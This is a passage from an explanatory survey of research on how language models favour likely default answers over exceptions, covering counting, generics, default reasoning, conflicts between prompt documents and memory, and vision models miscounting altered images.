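The strongest models no longer favor the likelier answer on short counting tasks. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many times a letter appeared in a sequence, adding one letter at a time. They measured the length up to which each model gave the exact count more often than not. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 letters and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96, so both can tell 29 letters from 30. The median was 50, and the best result was 627.

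When a model has to count past its capacity, its accuracy collapses quickly, and answers that are off by more than ten cluster on round numbers. The default still appears, but now mainly where counting fails. In the six open models that Dai and Fan examined internally, no layer they tested held an exact count beyond that point, so a round number there is more like a guess than a known answer being suppressed. Some errors are unrelated to round numbers. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, was often exactly 100 short.

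Thinking did not help overall. The median change in capacity across 77 models was zero, even though the typical model wrote 224 times as much text with thinking on. A model that writes a running total cannot mark which of many identical letters it has reached. Using a program avoids this problem. On other tasks with exact answers, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports 77 to 95% accuracy when models handed the work to a tool, compared with 17 to 45% when they wrote out their reasoning.

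Models that count repeated actions in videos also favor common numbers. In *RepProbe* (2026), the models answered 10 and 12 disproportionately often, and their counts tended to follow how common each number word is (a correlation of 0.41).

No published test appears to have repeated the comparison of likely and unlikely cipher messages on the leading models of late 2026. Given their progress in mathematics, these models probably decode short messages almost perfectly. But o1 improved most on likely sentences, so a high average score would not show that models decode unlikely messages as well as likely ones.

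### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Ciphers involve strange strings of letters, whereas an exception is usually an ordinary but unexpected statement. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested a closer case in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". Only the explorer could give a parking ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to cars.

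When the word that made a sentence impossible was related to the context and the word that made it possible was not, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time. Larger models did no better. In Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training.

This result is narrow. All the impossible sentences gave a human role to an inanimate thing, and the study used only 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. The models had no fine-tuning for conversation, and the study didn't ask them questions such as whether a brake can issue a ticket. It shows that related words can raise a sentence's probability enough to outweigh its impossibility, but a chatbot might still answer such a question correctly.

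### From ciphers to facts

The cipher results show that a model's bias toward likely answers can make it replace a right answer it has already worked out. If this happens when the model has just written out every letter, it could also happen when the model has only a weakly learned fact about a French actor to go on. But the size of the effect does not carry over from ciphers to facts like these, for three reasons.

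In a cipher, the unlikely answer is text that is improbable on its own, but "French" is a common word that is unexpected only because of Ceccaldi's surname. A general preference for common words would not favour "Italian" over "French", so the error requires a prior that depends on the name.

The comparison is also easier to interpret with a cipher, because likely and unlikely messages go through the same procedure, which a researcher can check letter by letter. With factual questions, there is often no visible step between the question and the answer, so a gap in accuracy could also come from the model storing some facts poorly.

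Finally, the instruction not to rely on prior knowledge suits prompts that state the exception or give enough information to work it out. In a closed-book question about Ceccaldi, his nationality is itself prior knowledge, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have to ignore what it remembers about him as well as the pattern in his name.

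## Can models hold a general rule and its exceptions together?

A model that ignored the pattern in names would stop calling Ceccaldi Italian, but it would also make mistakes about people who are Italian. It would do better to keep the general rule and make an exception only for him. Linguists and philosophers study this skill through generics, which are general statements that tolerate exceptions. For example, "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't.

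### Why generics are not frequency claims

People accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female". Only female ducks lay eggs, so the first statement cannot be true of more ducks than the second. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, use this pair to show that the truth of a generic does not simply depend on how common the property is. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true, although fewer than 1% of them do, according to Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*

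A generic does not seem to be true just because the property is more common in the category than elsewhere. Such a rule would explain why people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", since a mosquito is more likely to carry malaria than a random insect. But a bee is also more likely to be sterile than a random insect, because most bees are sterile workers, and people still reject "bees are sterile".

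In 2022, Ryu, Yang and Park asked people to rate generics and fitted a formula to the ratings. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, repeated the calculation for statements that give a category a property and got the same result:

acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC.

P is how likely people think a member of the category is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that category, from −3 to 3. Acceptability also runs from −3 to 3. For a property with P = 10, the formula gives −1.41 if C is 0 and 0.71 if C is 2, so people will accept a rare property if it is distinctive. For P = 90, it gives 1.79 and 2.31, so distinctiveness matters much less for common properties. P and C together account for 55% of the variation in people's ratings.

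Abassy and colleagues found that twelve language models weigh the two factors roughly as people do, though less clearly. Most of the larger models reject "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. The best predictor of a model's rating was whether it judged the statement accurate, but models also rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate, so they evidently do not treat generics as simple counts.

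A true generic doesn't always supply a default answer. For example, "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is a poor reason to think that a particular mosquito does. To estimate how common such generics are, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues put "all", "most" or "some" in front of generics from ordinary web text and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence most predictable to three Mistral models. "All" and "most" each did so about 40% of the time, and "some" did so about 18% of the time, so roughly a fifth of generics may be too weak to support a guess about an individual.

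### What a competent reasoner has to do

Suppose a user tells a model that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. The model can conclude that Tweety flies. If the user adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, the model should withdraw that conclusion. Logicians call this default reasoning, or non-monotonic reasoning, because a new premise can remove a conclusion. That never happens in ordinary deduction, where "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies whatever else the user adds.

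The right response depends on what the new information is about.

| What the user adds | "Birds fly" | "Tweety flies" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a penguin, and penguins don't fly | Keep | Withdraw |
| Another bird is a penguin, and penguins don't fly | Keep | Keep |
| Owls fly | Keep | Keep |
| Lions have manes | Keep | Keep |

If a model still answers that Tweety flies after the first addition, it has missed an exception. Rejecting the general rule "birds fly" after any of the four additions is the opposite mistake. Models also make this mistake in practical advice when they invoke an exception that doesn't apply.

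### Early work on exceptions

Databases of everyday knowledge list many general facts but few exceptions. A program that finds only "a penguin is a bird" and "birds can fly" will infer that penguins can fly. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to write the missing cases. They gave it an opening such as "Penguins can't", made it continue with a word such as "fly", and then used trained filters to remove false and irrelevant sentences. This produced 6,297 exceptions and 12,562 confirming cases for about 650 generics. The method's precision was 12.8 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3, a much larger model, given a few examples.

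The 2024 study by Allaway and colleagues expanded the collection to about 370,000 cases for nearly 17,000 generics. It added temporary exceptions, such as birds with a broken wing. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked whether the statements were true. In a sample of 500 that people had labelled, 11% of the statements it judged true were false, so some of the exceptions in the collection are not real.

The researchers used these cases to test whether models, like people, mistake generics for universal claims. In earlier experiments, people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. Even people who had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs accepted it in almost 20% of trials. Language models made the same mistake, and giving them exceptions reduced this tendency without removing it. The models readily inferred that an individual bird can fly, but they were less consistent about revising such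 conclusions when given new information.

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven open models would keep a generic they had accepted. Each prompt contained a question about a generic such as "Birds fly", the answer "yes", one new sentence, and the same question again. The new sentence was an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a confirming case ("Owls fly") or something unrelated ("Hoes can be used to cut grass").

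All seven models agreed significantly less often after each kind of sentence, although a competent reasoner would answer "yes" again every time. With everyday generics, agreement fell below 50% in four models after unrelated sentences. With abstract statements such as "Birds have property P", Mixtral's agreement fell below 10% even after a confirming case. OpenHermes, the most stable model, stayed above 85% after unrelated sentences with both kinds of statement.

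Agreement also fell when the researchers put the new sentence and the question in a fresh prompt. Repeating a question may imply that the first answer was wrong, but that cannot fully explain the drop. The abstract statements are weaker evidence than the everyday ones because a model has no information about whether birds have property P. Asking the models to think step by step did not make their answers stable.

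The drop after exceptions looks more like classical reasoning than the human non-monotonic reasoning Leidinger and colleagues say it is consistent with. By their own definitions, people still believe "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, while a classical reasoner would reject it.

### Twenty patterns of default reasoning

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference, with 20 examples of each. They also wrote versions with invented words, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean", so that knowledge of the world would not help. The models had to answer "yes" or "no", so guessing would score 50%.

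On the 15 patterns whose right answers are uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and a 2023 version of GPT-4 93.5%. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 92.7%. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48% and 58%, and Code Llama 34B scored 6.5%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

Several of the patterns match what a competent reasoner has to do. The table gives the average score of all 28 models on the versions with ordinary words.

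| Task | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 80.5% |
| Block the rule for a stated exception | Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety doesn't fly | 87.0% |
| Ignore a harmless detail | Tweety is also a sparrow, and still flies | 75.8% |
| Ignore an unrelated rule | Whales swim, and Tweety still flies | 73.0% |
| Apply the rule after an exception elsewhere | Heavy blocks are on the table. Blocks A and B are heavy. A is not on the table, but B is | 59.2% |

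The models did best at blocking the rule, probably because the prompt states outright that Tweety doesn't fly. They did worst when an exception concerned a different object. Models often failed to apply the rule to one block because the other was an exception, the same fault Leidinger and colleagues found. However, the average includes many weak models, and most of the newer and larger ones did well on this pattern too. The prompt is also longer than the Tweety prompt, which may have made it harder for the weaker models.

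In another pattern, two rules conflict. Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, we can't conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't. The Claude models generally scored above 80% on this pattern, but versions of GPT-4 ranged from below chance to 100%.

High scores on these patterns don't show that a model understands a generic as a rule with exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken therefore also asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It doesn't, because Chuck could be an exception, but it would follow if the first premise were "All cats are cute". On questions of this form, the models answered "yes" about 75% of the time on average, whether or not the premise included "all".

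### What step-by-step reasoning did

Chain-of-thought prompting usually made the answers worse in this evaluation, although reasoning step by step might be expected to help a model notice exceptions. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without it, it lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14 percentage points.

Three older models account for more than half of that drop. Llama 2 Chat 70B and 13B each lost about 41 points, and Yi Chat 34B lost 33. The other 15 models lost 5.6 points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score hardly changed, and four models improved, including two versions of GPT-4o that gained 17.4 and 5.0 points.

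Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers and found four kinds of error. In some answers, the model treated an exception as proof that the rule was false. In others, it required deductive certainty when the question called only for a reasonable conclusion, or it rejected a generic statement because the statement might not hold for a large enough majority. In the fourth kind, the steps were sound but the final answer contradicted them, as when GPT-4 decoded every letter of a cipher correctly and then wrote a different word.

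The first three errors come from applying the wrong standard, so more steps would not necessarily correct them. None of the 28 models had been trained to do the kind of thinking before answering that improved recall in the WikiProfile tests, so the result may not apply to models that have.

### Rules that should bend with the context

Kirkpatrick and Sterken supplied the rule in the prompt. With LECAT, Mun and colleagues studied rules that models learn from their training text, and whether context changes how strongly a model applies them. Their measure compares the probability of the expected word with that of the model's favourite word:

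G = log p(expected word) − log p(most probable word).

If a model gives "fast" a probability of 10% after "Airplanes are" and gives its favourite word 20%, then G = log 0.5 = −0.69. If "fast" is itself the favourite, G is 0. A model that has learned the rule flexibly should produce values of G in this order, from highest to lowest:

1. a strengthening context: "Airplanes with strong engines are fast"
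2. the plain rule: "Airplanes are fast"
3. an irrelevant detail: "Red airplanes are fast"
4. a weakening context: "Airplanes with broken engines are fast"
5. a contradiction: "Slow airplanes are fast".

The second and third values should be about equal. Each neighbouring pair in the list is a separate test, and a model passes if the two values are in the right order. A model giving random values would pass about half the time.

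Mun and colleagues applied the tests to 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow. They took 100 from studies of people, including 50 stereotypes about nationality or gender, and 99 from what the models tended to write. They tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sizes of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. None of these versions had been fine-tuned for conversation.

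| Test | Share of pairs passed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening context above plain rule | Fell from 81.9% in the smallest Pythia to 51.3% in Pythia-6.9B and 49.7% in OLMo 3 32B |
| Plain rule at least level with irrelevant detail | Rose from 71.4% in the smallest Pythia to 95.5% in Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B |
| Irrelevant detail above weakening context | 44.7 to 58.3% across all sizes |
| Weakening context above contradiction | 10.1 to 24.1% across all sizes |

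The third test comes closest to measuring whether a model notices an exception. A model should rate "fast" as less likely for an airplane with a broken engine than for a red airplane, but models of every size scored near chance. The high scores on the second test are less informative than they seem, because a model that had memorized "airplanes are fast" but could not extend it to red airplanes would also pass.

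The wording of the test sentences may partly explain the very low scores on the last test. "Slow" is closely related to "fast", and related words can make an impossible sentence more probable, as in the example of the car and the brake. Some of the weakening contexts also rule out the feature as firmly as a contradiction would. For "pigs" and "intelligent", they include toy pigs and plastic pigs, and it is unclear why a toy pig should count as more intelligent than an unintelligent pig.

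Mun and colleagues then looked for features of the training text that are associated with better scores. The most flexible rules in OLMo 3 included "scissors are dangerous", which its training text often ties to particular circumstances. The least flexible included "hamsters are nocturnal" and "blueberries are rich in antioxidants", which writers tend to repeat as bare facts.

The overall statistics give little support to the idea that repetition leads to memorization, although these examples fit it. Only two of the correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests. In Pythia-12B, scores were slightly higher when the category and feature occurred together unusually often (r = 0.13). In OLMo 3 32B, they were slightly higher when more of the text described strengthening contexts (r = 0.16). Each of these correlations explains less than 3% of the variation. Pairs with more exceptions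 in the training text had lower scores at every size of Pythia, but none of those correlations was significant.

### Training on rules, exceptions or both

To control the training text, Mun and colleagues trained models with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. They inserted stories about two invented categories, for which the rules were "valins are poor" and "pezzdens are fast". Some models saw only one kind of story:

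- Repetition stories state the rule directly.
- Instance stories describe several named valins, all of them poor.
- Exception stories describe a valin who is not poor, without giving a reason or mentioning the rule.
- Context stories describe circumstances that make valins poor, such as a flood, or stop them being poor, such as winning a prize.

Other models received all the kinds, in random order or from easy to hard. The table shows the average over all four tests and the score for ranking the plain rule at least as high as an irrelevant detail.

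| Training stories | All four tests | Keeping the plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, random order | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Mixture, easy to hard | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Contexts only | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Repetition only | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Instances only | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Exceptions only | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Repetition preserved the plain rule best, but the model could hardly adapt the rule to context. A strengthening context, such as having no money, raised the probability of "poor" above its level in the plain sentence only 3% of the time. With context stories, it did so 62% of the time, but the plain rule became weaker.

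The model trained on repetition also scored 0.87 for ranking an irrelevant detail above a weakening context, although its stories contained no weakening contexts. The score probably reflects differences in wording, not an inference that valins with a lot of coins are less likely to be poor. "The valins with a lot of coins are" differs more from the sentence the model had memorized than "The short valins are" does. The same explanation fits the model's failure with strengthening contexts, which also add several words.

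Mun and colleagues' experiment shows that exceptions cannot teach a rule by themselves. The model they trained on exceptions had never been given the rule, and none of the valins in its stories were poor. A person who read only those stories would not conclude that valins are poor either. Mun and colleagues conclude that exceptions alone largely erase the rule, but the experiment does not show that adding exceptions to text that also states the rule would erase it.

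The mixture did best overall, but its score of 0.51 is hardly better than chance. Like the open models, all the small models did very badly at ranking a weakening context above a contradiction. The test sentences are doubtful here too, since "valins with a lot of money" are hardly less rich than "rich valins". Without that test, the mixture would still beat repetition, but only by about 0.64 to 0.60.

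It is also uncertain because the mixture contained more distinct stories than the single kinds did, so variety in general may have helped. There were only two invented categories, and the published margins of error reflect variation during training, not between separately trained models. The model was also tiny, at 68 million parameters, and larger ones might combine the rule and its exceptions more easily.

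### When several cases break the rule

A single bird that cannot fly may be injured, and a learner can only memorize a one-off case like that. Several flightless birds of the same kind suggest a second rule, such as "penguins don't fly". A learner that finds this rule can predict further exceptions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* with a puzzle about 16 positions, each labelled 0 or 1. Under the ordinary rule, every position at or above a threshold is labelled 1. Under a richer rule, only positions within an interval are labelled 1, so the labels return to 0 above it. Random errors flip 8% of the labels.

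In one example, a threshold at position 4 fits every observation except two labels at position 15, and the learner has never seen position 16. Position 16 should be a 1 if 15 is a lone exception, or a 0 if the true rule is an interval that ends at 14. Exact calculation gives a probability of 71% for the interval and 21% for the lone exception.

The researchers compared pairs of sequences that fit the threshold rule equally badly, but only one sequence in each pair had anomalies placed where a single interval could explain them. They measured how much further a model's predictions moved towards the interval rule in that sequence than in the other, then divided this by the same difference for a Bayesian learner.

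With three anomalous positions, the share was between 0.09 and 0.43 for 14 language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It was above 0.80 for a Bayesian learner, even one that gave the richer rules a prior probability of only 0.5%. If the evidence should raise the probability of a label from 50% to 88%, a model with a share of 0.43 would raise it to 70%, and one with a share of 0.09 would raise it to 54%.

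The models also changed their predictions in regions where the rule had not failed. An interval that ends at 14 agrees with the threshold rule at lower positions, so anomalies above 14 should hardly affect predictions there, but the models shifted those predictions too. Similarly, the models in Leidinger and colleagues' tests gave up "birds fly" after the prompt mentioned penguins.

A low prior cannot explain this weak response, because none of the models updated as a Bayesian learner would with any fixed prior. The puzzle is artificial, though, and a model might do better with birds than with numbered positions.

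Li and colleagues also let 13 of the models choose whether to pay for predictions that take the richer rules into account. Where paying was the best choice, the models' own predictions had already moved towards the interval rule at 53 to 65% of points, yet ten of the 13 never chose to pay. When the researchers stated how much the richer rules would gain, most models' choices changed with that figure but not with the price. Three models that could reason at length weighed the gain against the price correctly. When given only the observations, just one of these three, Qwen 3 8B, finished its reasoning, and it failed to work out the gain.

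## What happens when the exception is in front of the model?

A user who wants to know Ceccaldi's native language can paste his biography into the prompt, so the model doesn't need to remember him. A photograph or a patient's account of their symptoms can also supply an exceptional fact. If the model still gives the default answer, either it misread the material or its prior outweighed what it read.

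### How researchers create a knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a model's parametric knowledge and the material in its prompt. Researchers usually create one in four steps:

1. Ask a question without any document. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers 1889.
2. Take a passage that contains this answer and replace it with another of the same type, such as 1921.
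3. Put the altered passage in the prompt and ask again.
4. Record whether the model answers 1889, 1921 or something else.

The alteration is needed because an answer of 1889 to the original passage could come from either the passage or the model's memory.

Results depend heavily on how researchers alter the passage. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to leftover clues to the original answer. For example, a passage with a new opening date for the Eiffel Tower may still mention the World's Fair of 1889.

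ClashEval, a 2024 study by Wu, Wu and Zou, gave models documents containing false values and varied how far those values were from the true ones. Models replaced a correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the true one, or when their confidence in the answer they gave without the document was high.

### Do larger models resist documents more?

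*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, with GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small commercial model from 2024. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. The test used 1,000 questions from each of three standard collections. Software replaced the right answer in each document with an invented one, and the models were instructed to use only the text. They could generate at most five tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

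The table shows how often each model favoured the original, correct answer.

| Model | No document | Unaltered document | Altered document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.6% | 95.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.9% | 92.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 55.9% | 91.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o mini kept its own answer in 47.1% of the conflicts, while the two small models mostly followed the document. The paper calls the tendency to override the document "prior dominance".

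The scoring rule probably exaggerates how often models keep the original answer. An answer counts if its average probability per token is above 5%, so a model that gave the original answer 10% and the invented one 85% would count as having kept the original, although it would produce the invented one.

GPT-4o mini also had more prior knowledge. Assuming that every answer that survived the alteration was one the model had favoured without a document, GPT-4o mini and the largest Qwen model each kept 76% of the answers they had favoured, and the two smaller models kept 64 to 65%. By this estimate, size still seems to matter, but the commercial model kept its answers no more often than the largest open one, which weakens the paper's suggestion that safety training in commercial products adds to the effect. As Or acknowledges, larger models may also be better at recognising invented names as fakes.

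Size made almost no difference to how well the Qwen models used a correct document. The paper measures this with the share of a model's uncertainty that the document removes:

1 − (uncertainty with the document / uncertainty without it).

Uncertainty is the average of −log P over the tokens of the right answer, where P is the probability the model assigns to each token. If a document raises the probability of a one-token answer from 10% to 80%, uncertainty falls from 2.30 to 0.22, which gives a score of 0.90. The three Qwen models scored between 0.86 and 0.87, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.78.

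### The strength and uniqueness of a memory

Two properties of a stored fact, which Jeripity Venkata calls strength and uniqueness, might make a model keep using it when the prompt contradicts it. Strength is how often the fact appeared in training. Uniqueness is whether the training text gives one version of the fact or several. The name of a famous film's director is both strong and unique, whereas Frederick Douglass's birth year is well documented but appears in two versions.

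The study used 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It estimated strength from the subject's Wikipedia page views and uniqueness from how rarely people had edited its Wikidata entry. The two measures had almost no correlation (−0.002). Each "document" was one sentence with a confidently worded false answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

The table shows how often five models adopted the false answer. In the middle two columns, the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 of the questions.

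| Model | Document alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

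Once a model had committed to an answer, it resisted more when the subject was famous, although the effect in Gemini was too small to be reliable. Uniqueness had no measurable effect once the analysis controlled for strength. But this may have been a poor test of uniqueness, because edits to a film's entry usually concern something other than its director, and directors of old films don't change. Earlier work by Marjanović and colleagues, which included disputed and changing facts, found uniqueness to be the better predictor.

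Instructions mattered more than either property. All five models followed the document every time when instructed to use only it, but three of them nearly always ignored the same sentence when instructed to use their own knowledge.

These results are encouraging for a user who pastes in Ceccaldi's biography. He is obscure, and most of these models readily adopt a plainly stated fact about an obscure subject. They might do so less readily if they had answered "Italian" earlier in the conversation. A document is also easiest to follow when it states the answer outright, but a biography may only mention where Ceccaldi was born, so the model has to infer the answer.

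Ceccaldi's case also differs from those in the experiment because the text conflicts with a pattern in names rather than a stored fact about him. Mistral-7B's error about Li Wei, whom the prompt placed in Russia, shows that in at least one small model a pattern can override a stated fact.

### When a model should resist

The altered documents in these experiments are false, so a model that answers 1889 despite a passage that gives 1921 is right about the Eiffel Tower. When a model misses a documented exception, the document is right and the model's prior is wrong. The fact that a model often resists false documents therefore does not show that it would reject true but surprising ones.

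How far to trust a surprising document depends on its source. In the earlier example, the odds were 19 to 1 that a man with Ceccaldi's kind of name is Italian. Suppose a reference work lists him as French, and that it correctly lists 90% of French people as French. The other figure needed is how often it wrongly lists Italians as French:

- If it does so 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90 / 10 = 9. The odds that he is French are 9 to 19, or 32%.
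- If it does so 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90 / 1 = 90. The odds are 90 to 19, or 83%.

The second case is probably more realistic for names. A careless editor who guesses from the surname will list some French people as Italian, but has little reason to list an Italian as French. A stated exception can therefore deserve more trust than the source's overall error rate suggests. This reasoning does not apply to text written to mislead the model.

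The right answer also depends on the user's request. If a user asks what a contract's terms are, the model should give those terms, however unusual they are. The GPT-4o mini experiment used this kind of request, so answering from memory was an error even when the remembered fact was true.

### Errors that do not repeat the memorised fact

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoReason* that when models misread a rewritten document, they rarely give the answer from the original. This suggests that memory does not regularly displace the text. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in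 order.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made 1.8 times as many errors. But only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to the reasoning questions repeated the fact from the original article.

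This is good evidence that familiar material helps models reason in ways other than supplying the answer, but weaker evidence that memory seldom overrides a document. A fully rewritten article mentions an invented space programme with an invented crew, so little in it would trigger a model's memory of Apollo, whereas a biography of Ceccaldi still contains the surname that suggests "Italian".

In a second experiment, which comes closer to that situation, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, so familiar subjects appeared beside false statements about them. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain the recovery, because fully invented articles are the least familiar. Mixing true and false details apparently causes additional errors. The count of repeated facts covers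 only the fully rewritten articles, so it does not show whether the models answered from memory in the mixed ones.

Reasoning did not close the gap in scores between real and invented articles. The version of OLMo 3 7B trained to think before answering scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on the reasoning questions about real articles and 12.6 points higher on those about invented ones.

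### Animals with an extra leg

Pictures avoid the problem of false documents. Even if a photograph of a five-legged dog is fake, a model asked how many legs the dog in the photograph has should answer "five".

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with vision language models, which take images and text as input. They had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

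The models' average accuracy was 2.12%, and 94.14% of the wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. On a sample of unaltered pictures, the same models made no mistakes. People can count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

The share of usual answers is less conclusive than it looks. Every altered animal had exactly one leg too many, so a model that tried to count and overlooked a leg would also arrive at the usual number. Three further results make simple miscounting less likely as the full explanation:

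- A simple classifier could read the number of legs from the output of the models' vision components with 95.26% accuracy. The necessary information had therefore reached the model, although the rest of the network may not have been able to use it.
- The models did badly on six other kinds of altered image too, including logos, flags and game boards. Removing the background from all seven kinds raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. The objects to count were still there, but the models had fewer clues to what the picture showed.
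- When the researchers asked directly whether an altered picture showed the normal version, as in "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models answered correctly only 25% of the time.

A default answer can also come from the picture. The researchers drew grids in which the number of marks per square followed a regular pattern, then broke the pattern in one square. The models counted the marks in that square correctly 22% of the time. More than half of their wrong answers were the number that fitted the pattern. The grids were new, so the models could not have memorised the usual count.

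On part of the benchmark, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models generated more reasoning text, then declined as they generated still more. Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge images raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, largely because it used these tools on fewer than a third of the questions.

Image generators seem to have similar defaults. When asked for an Audi logo with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four. Researchers used Gemini to make altered pictures for two tasks in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026). They accepted 89% of the pictures with unusual colours but only 36% of those with an unusual number of parts. Some pictures were rejected only because they were ambiguous or badly drawn.

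### Larger changes and newer models

*CounterCount* separates miscounting from default answers more clearly, because many of its altered pictures change the count by more than one. In this benchmark, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) pair ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a giraffe with one head and the same giraffe with five. The 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, from spiders and cars to flags and food. Most of the counts are small, so counting should be easy.

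The researchers gave 16 models four answers to choose from, one of which was always the usual count. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The usual count made up 77% of the errors on altered pictures, whereas it would have made up about 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. When the models had no answer options, the usual count still made up 74% of the errors.

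People got 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. These figures come from majority votes among 25 people per picture, so a typical individual probably did slightly worse.

The models were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed and 22 to 36% of those with parts added. This may be partly because a three-legged gecko looks like an ordinary gecko with one leg out of sight. The models were also far more accurate on buildings (82%) than on insects and other crawling creatures (20%).

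Some of the errors do reflect difficulty with counting. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more.

Alzahrani and colleagues then examined what sets off the default answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must recognise the subject from the picture. The following changes all helped a little:

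| Change | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some pictures have unrealistic counts | 4.3 points |
| Turning on thinking, in four models | 3.8 points |
| Making the network give more weight to the parts to be counted | 3.3 points |

The last change adds no information to the picture, which suggests the models had underused what was already there. Its gain is somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results.

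Two of the 16 models were recent commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. Both did worse on the altered pictures than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%). The two commercial models ran with thinking turned off and are not the strongest models of late 2026, so leading models that can think and zoom in may do considerably better.

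Showing the model the original picture for comparison helps, but accuracy stays low. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 26.7% of counting questions correctly when it saw the original and altered pictures together, 11.6 percentage points more than with the altered picture alone. On medical images, its accuracy with both pictures was 39.9%.

### A patient who does not fit the pattern

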